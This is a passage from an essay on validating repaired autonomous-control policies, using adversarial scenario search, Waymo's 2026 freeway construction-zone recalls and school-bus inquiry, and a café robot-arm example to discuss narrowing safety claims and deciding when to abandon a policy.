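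The gain on the pool scenarios, from 36% to about 72%, is the larger of the two but the weaker evidence. These scenarios came from the same 30 training runs as the policies under test. Only about one in thirty came from any given policy's own run, so memorisation can't explain much of the gain. But the search targeted earlier versions of these policies, and the finished versions might have new weaknesses that these scenarios miss.

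The result on random scenarios is more convincing because those scenarios were new to every policy and resembled the baseline's training, which should have favoured the baseline. To find out how much of the fault remains, a tester would freeze the repaired policy and run the search against it again. Even on random scenarios, the repaired policy still broke the rule in about one encounter in ten. Müller and colleagues suggest adding a separate controller that takes over whenever the policy is about to break the rule. Engineers could prove in advance that this controller obeys the rule, which they can't easily do for the policy.

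### Narrowing the claim

An engineer who can't repair a policy quickly can restrict where it runs. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, has done this twice on freeways. In June 2026 it recalled nearly 3,900 cars after some had driven past ramp closures and into construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. It had already paused freeway rides, and after making corrections it gradually resumed them from late July.

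The same kind of failure recurred. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. A spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that the incidents followed restrictions and corrective actions taken over similar incidents in May. Driving in traffic in autumn 2026 in effect served as the new search for failures, and it showed that the repair had not prevented them.

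Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in all its markets. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that its cars kept running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. California will lift the ban once Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones and other hazards.

Excluding freeways is an honest way for Waymo to narrow its claim. The company gave up valuable driving, and anyone can check whether a road is a freeway. Waymo can also enforce the limit because it chooses the routes.

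Suppose Waymo had instead kept its cars on freeways and claimed only that they drive safely there "except in unusual lane closures". Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company attributed the failures to unusual circumstances. But a car that doesn't recognise a closed lane can't keep out of it, so the exception would excuse the failures while leaving road workers at risk. The engineer would make the same mistake if she said that her arm works "unless the tray has moved too far for it to detect". She could honestly say that it works when the tray is within a centimetre of its old spot, and mark that spot with tape for the café staff.

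A claim can also lose its content gradually. Suppose the engineer excludes the left corner after one failure, the far edge after the next and dim light after a third. Each exclusion may be precise and checkable, but none helps her predict how the policy will perform on the rest of the table. If new searches keep finding failures within the remaining range, she is excluding the conditions where failures occurred without identifying their cause.

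A narrowed claim therefore needs its own test that targets the suspected cause. Waymo's cars failed to respond properly to closed lanes on freeways, and city streets have closed lanes too. Keeping the cars off freeways avoids the most dangerous closures, where traffic is fast, but it doesn't show that the cars can handle closures on city streets, so a tester should check those first.

Waymo's overall safety record can't show whether a repair worked. Over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, the company found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The closed-lane incidents caused no collisions, so they would not appear in that figure however often they happened. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and cars change constantly, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from old miles.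 Every repair produces a new policy, and nobody can drive another 270 million miles to test each one. A company has to assume that an update leaves most behaviour unchanged, and it should check this by rerunning a sample of the old tests.

A second Waymo repair shows how hard it can be to tell whether a fix worked. In late 2025 the company updated its software because its cars sometimes passed stopped school buses. The US road safety regulator has opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 of the cars, since most of the recorded incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). That is some evidence that later changes helped, but schools close for much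 of the summer, and a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation. To interpret seven or eight months without one, the regulator would need to know how many stopped buses the cars encountered and how many of those encounters were recorded.

### When to give up

Lakatos set no deadline for abandoning a theory, because a theory in trouble may recover, and he thought scientists should keep it until they have a better one. An engineer can abandon a failing policy without having a better one, since the café can go back to having a person carry the cups if the arm keeps failing.

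She can compare how many trials it takes to refute each repaired version. If the same search needs 30 trials to find a miss in the first arm, 400 in the second and 6,000 in the third, the repairs are addressing the cause, and another round may be worth its cost. If it needs about 30 trials every time, more demonstrations of the latest failure probably won't help, and she should change the design or drop the arm. She should also test a competitor's arm. If that arm has a similar price and survives an equally strong search, the café owner has little reason to wait for the next repair.
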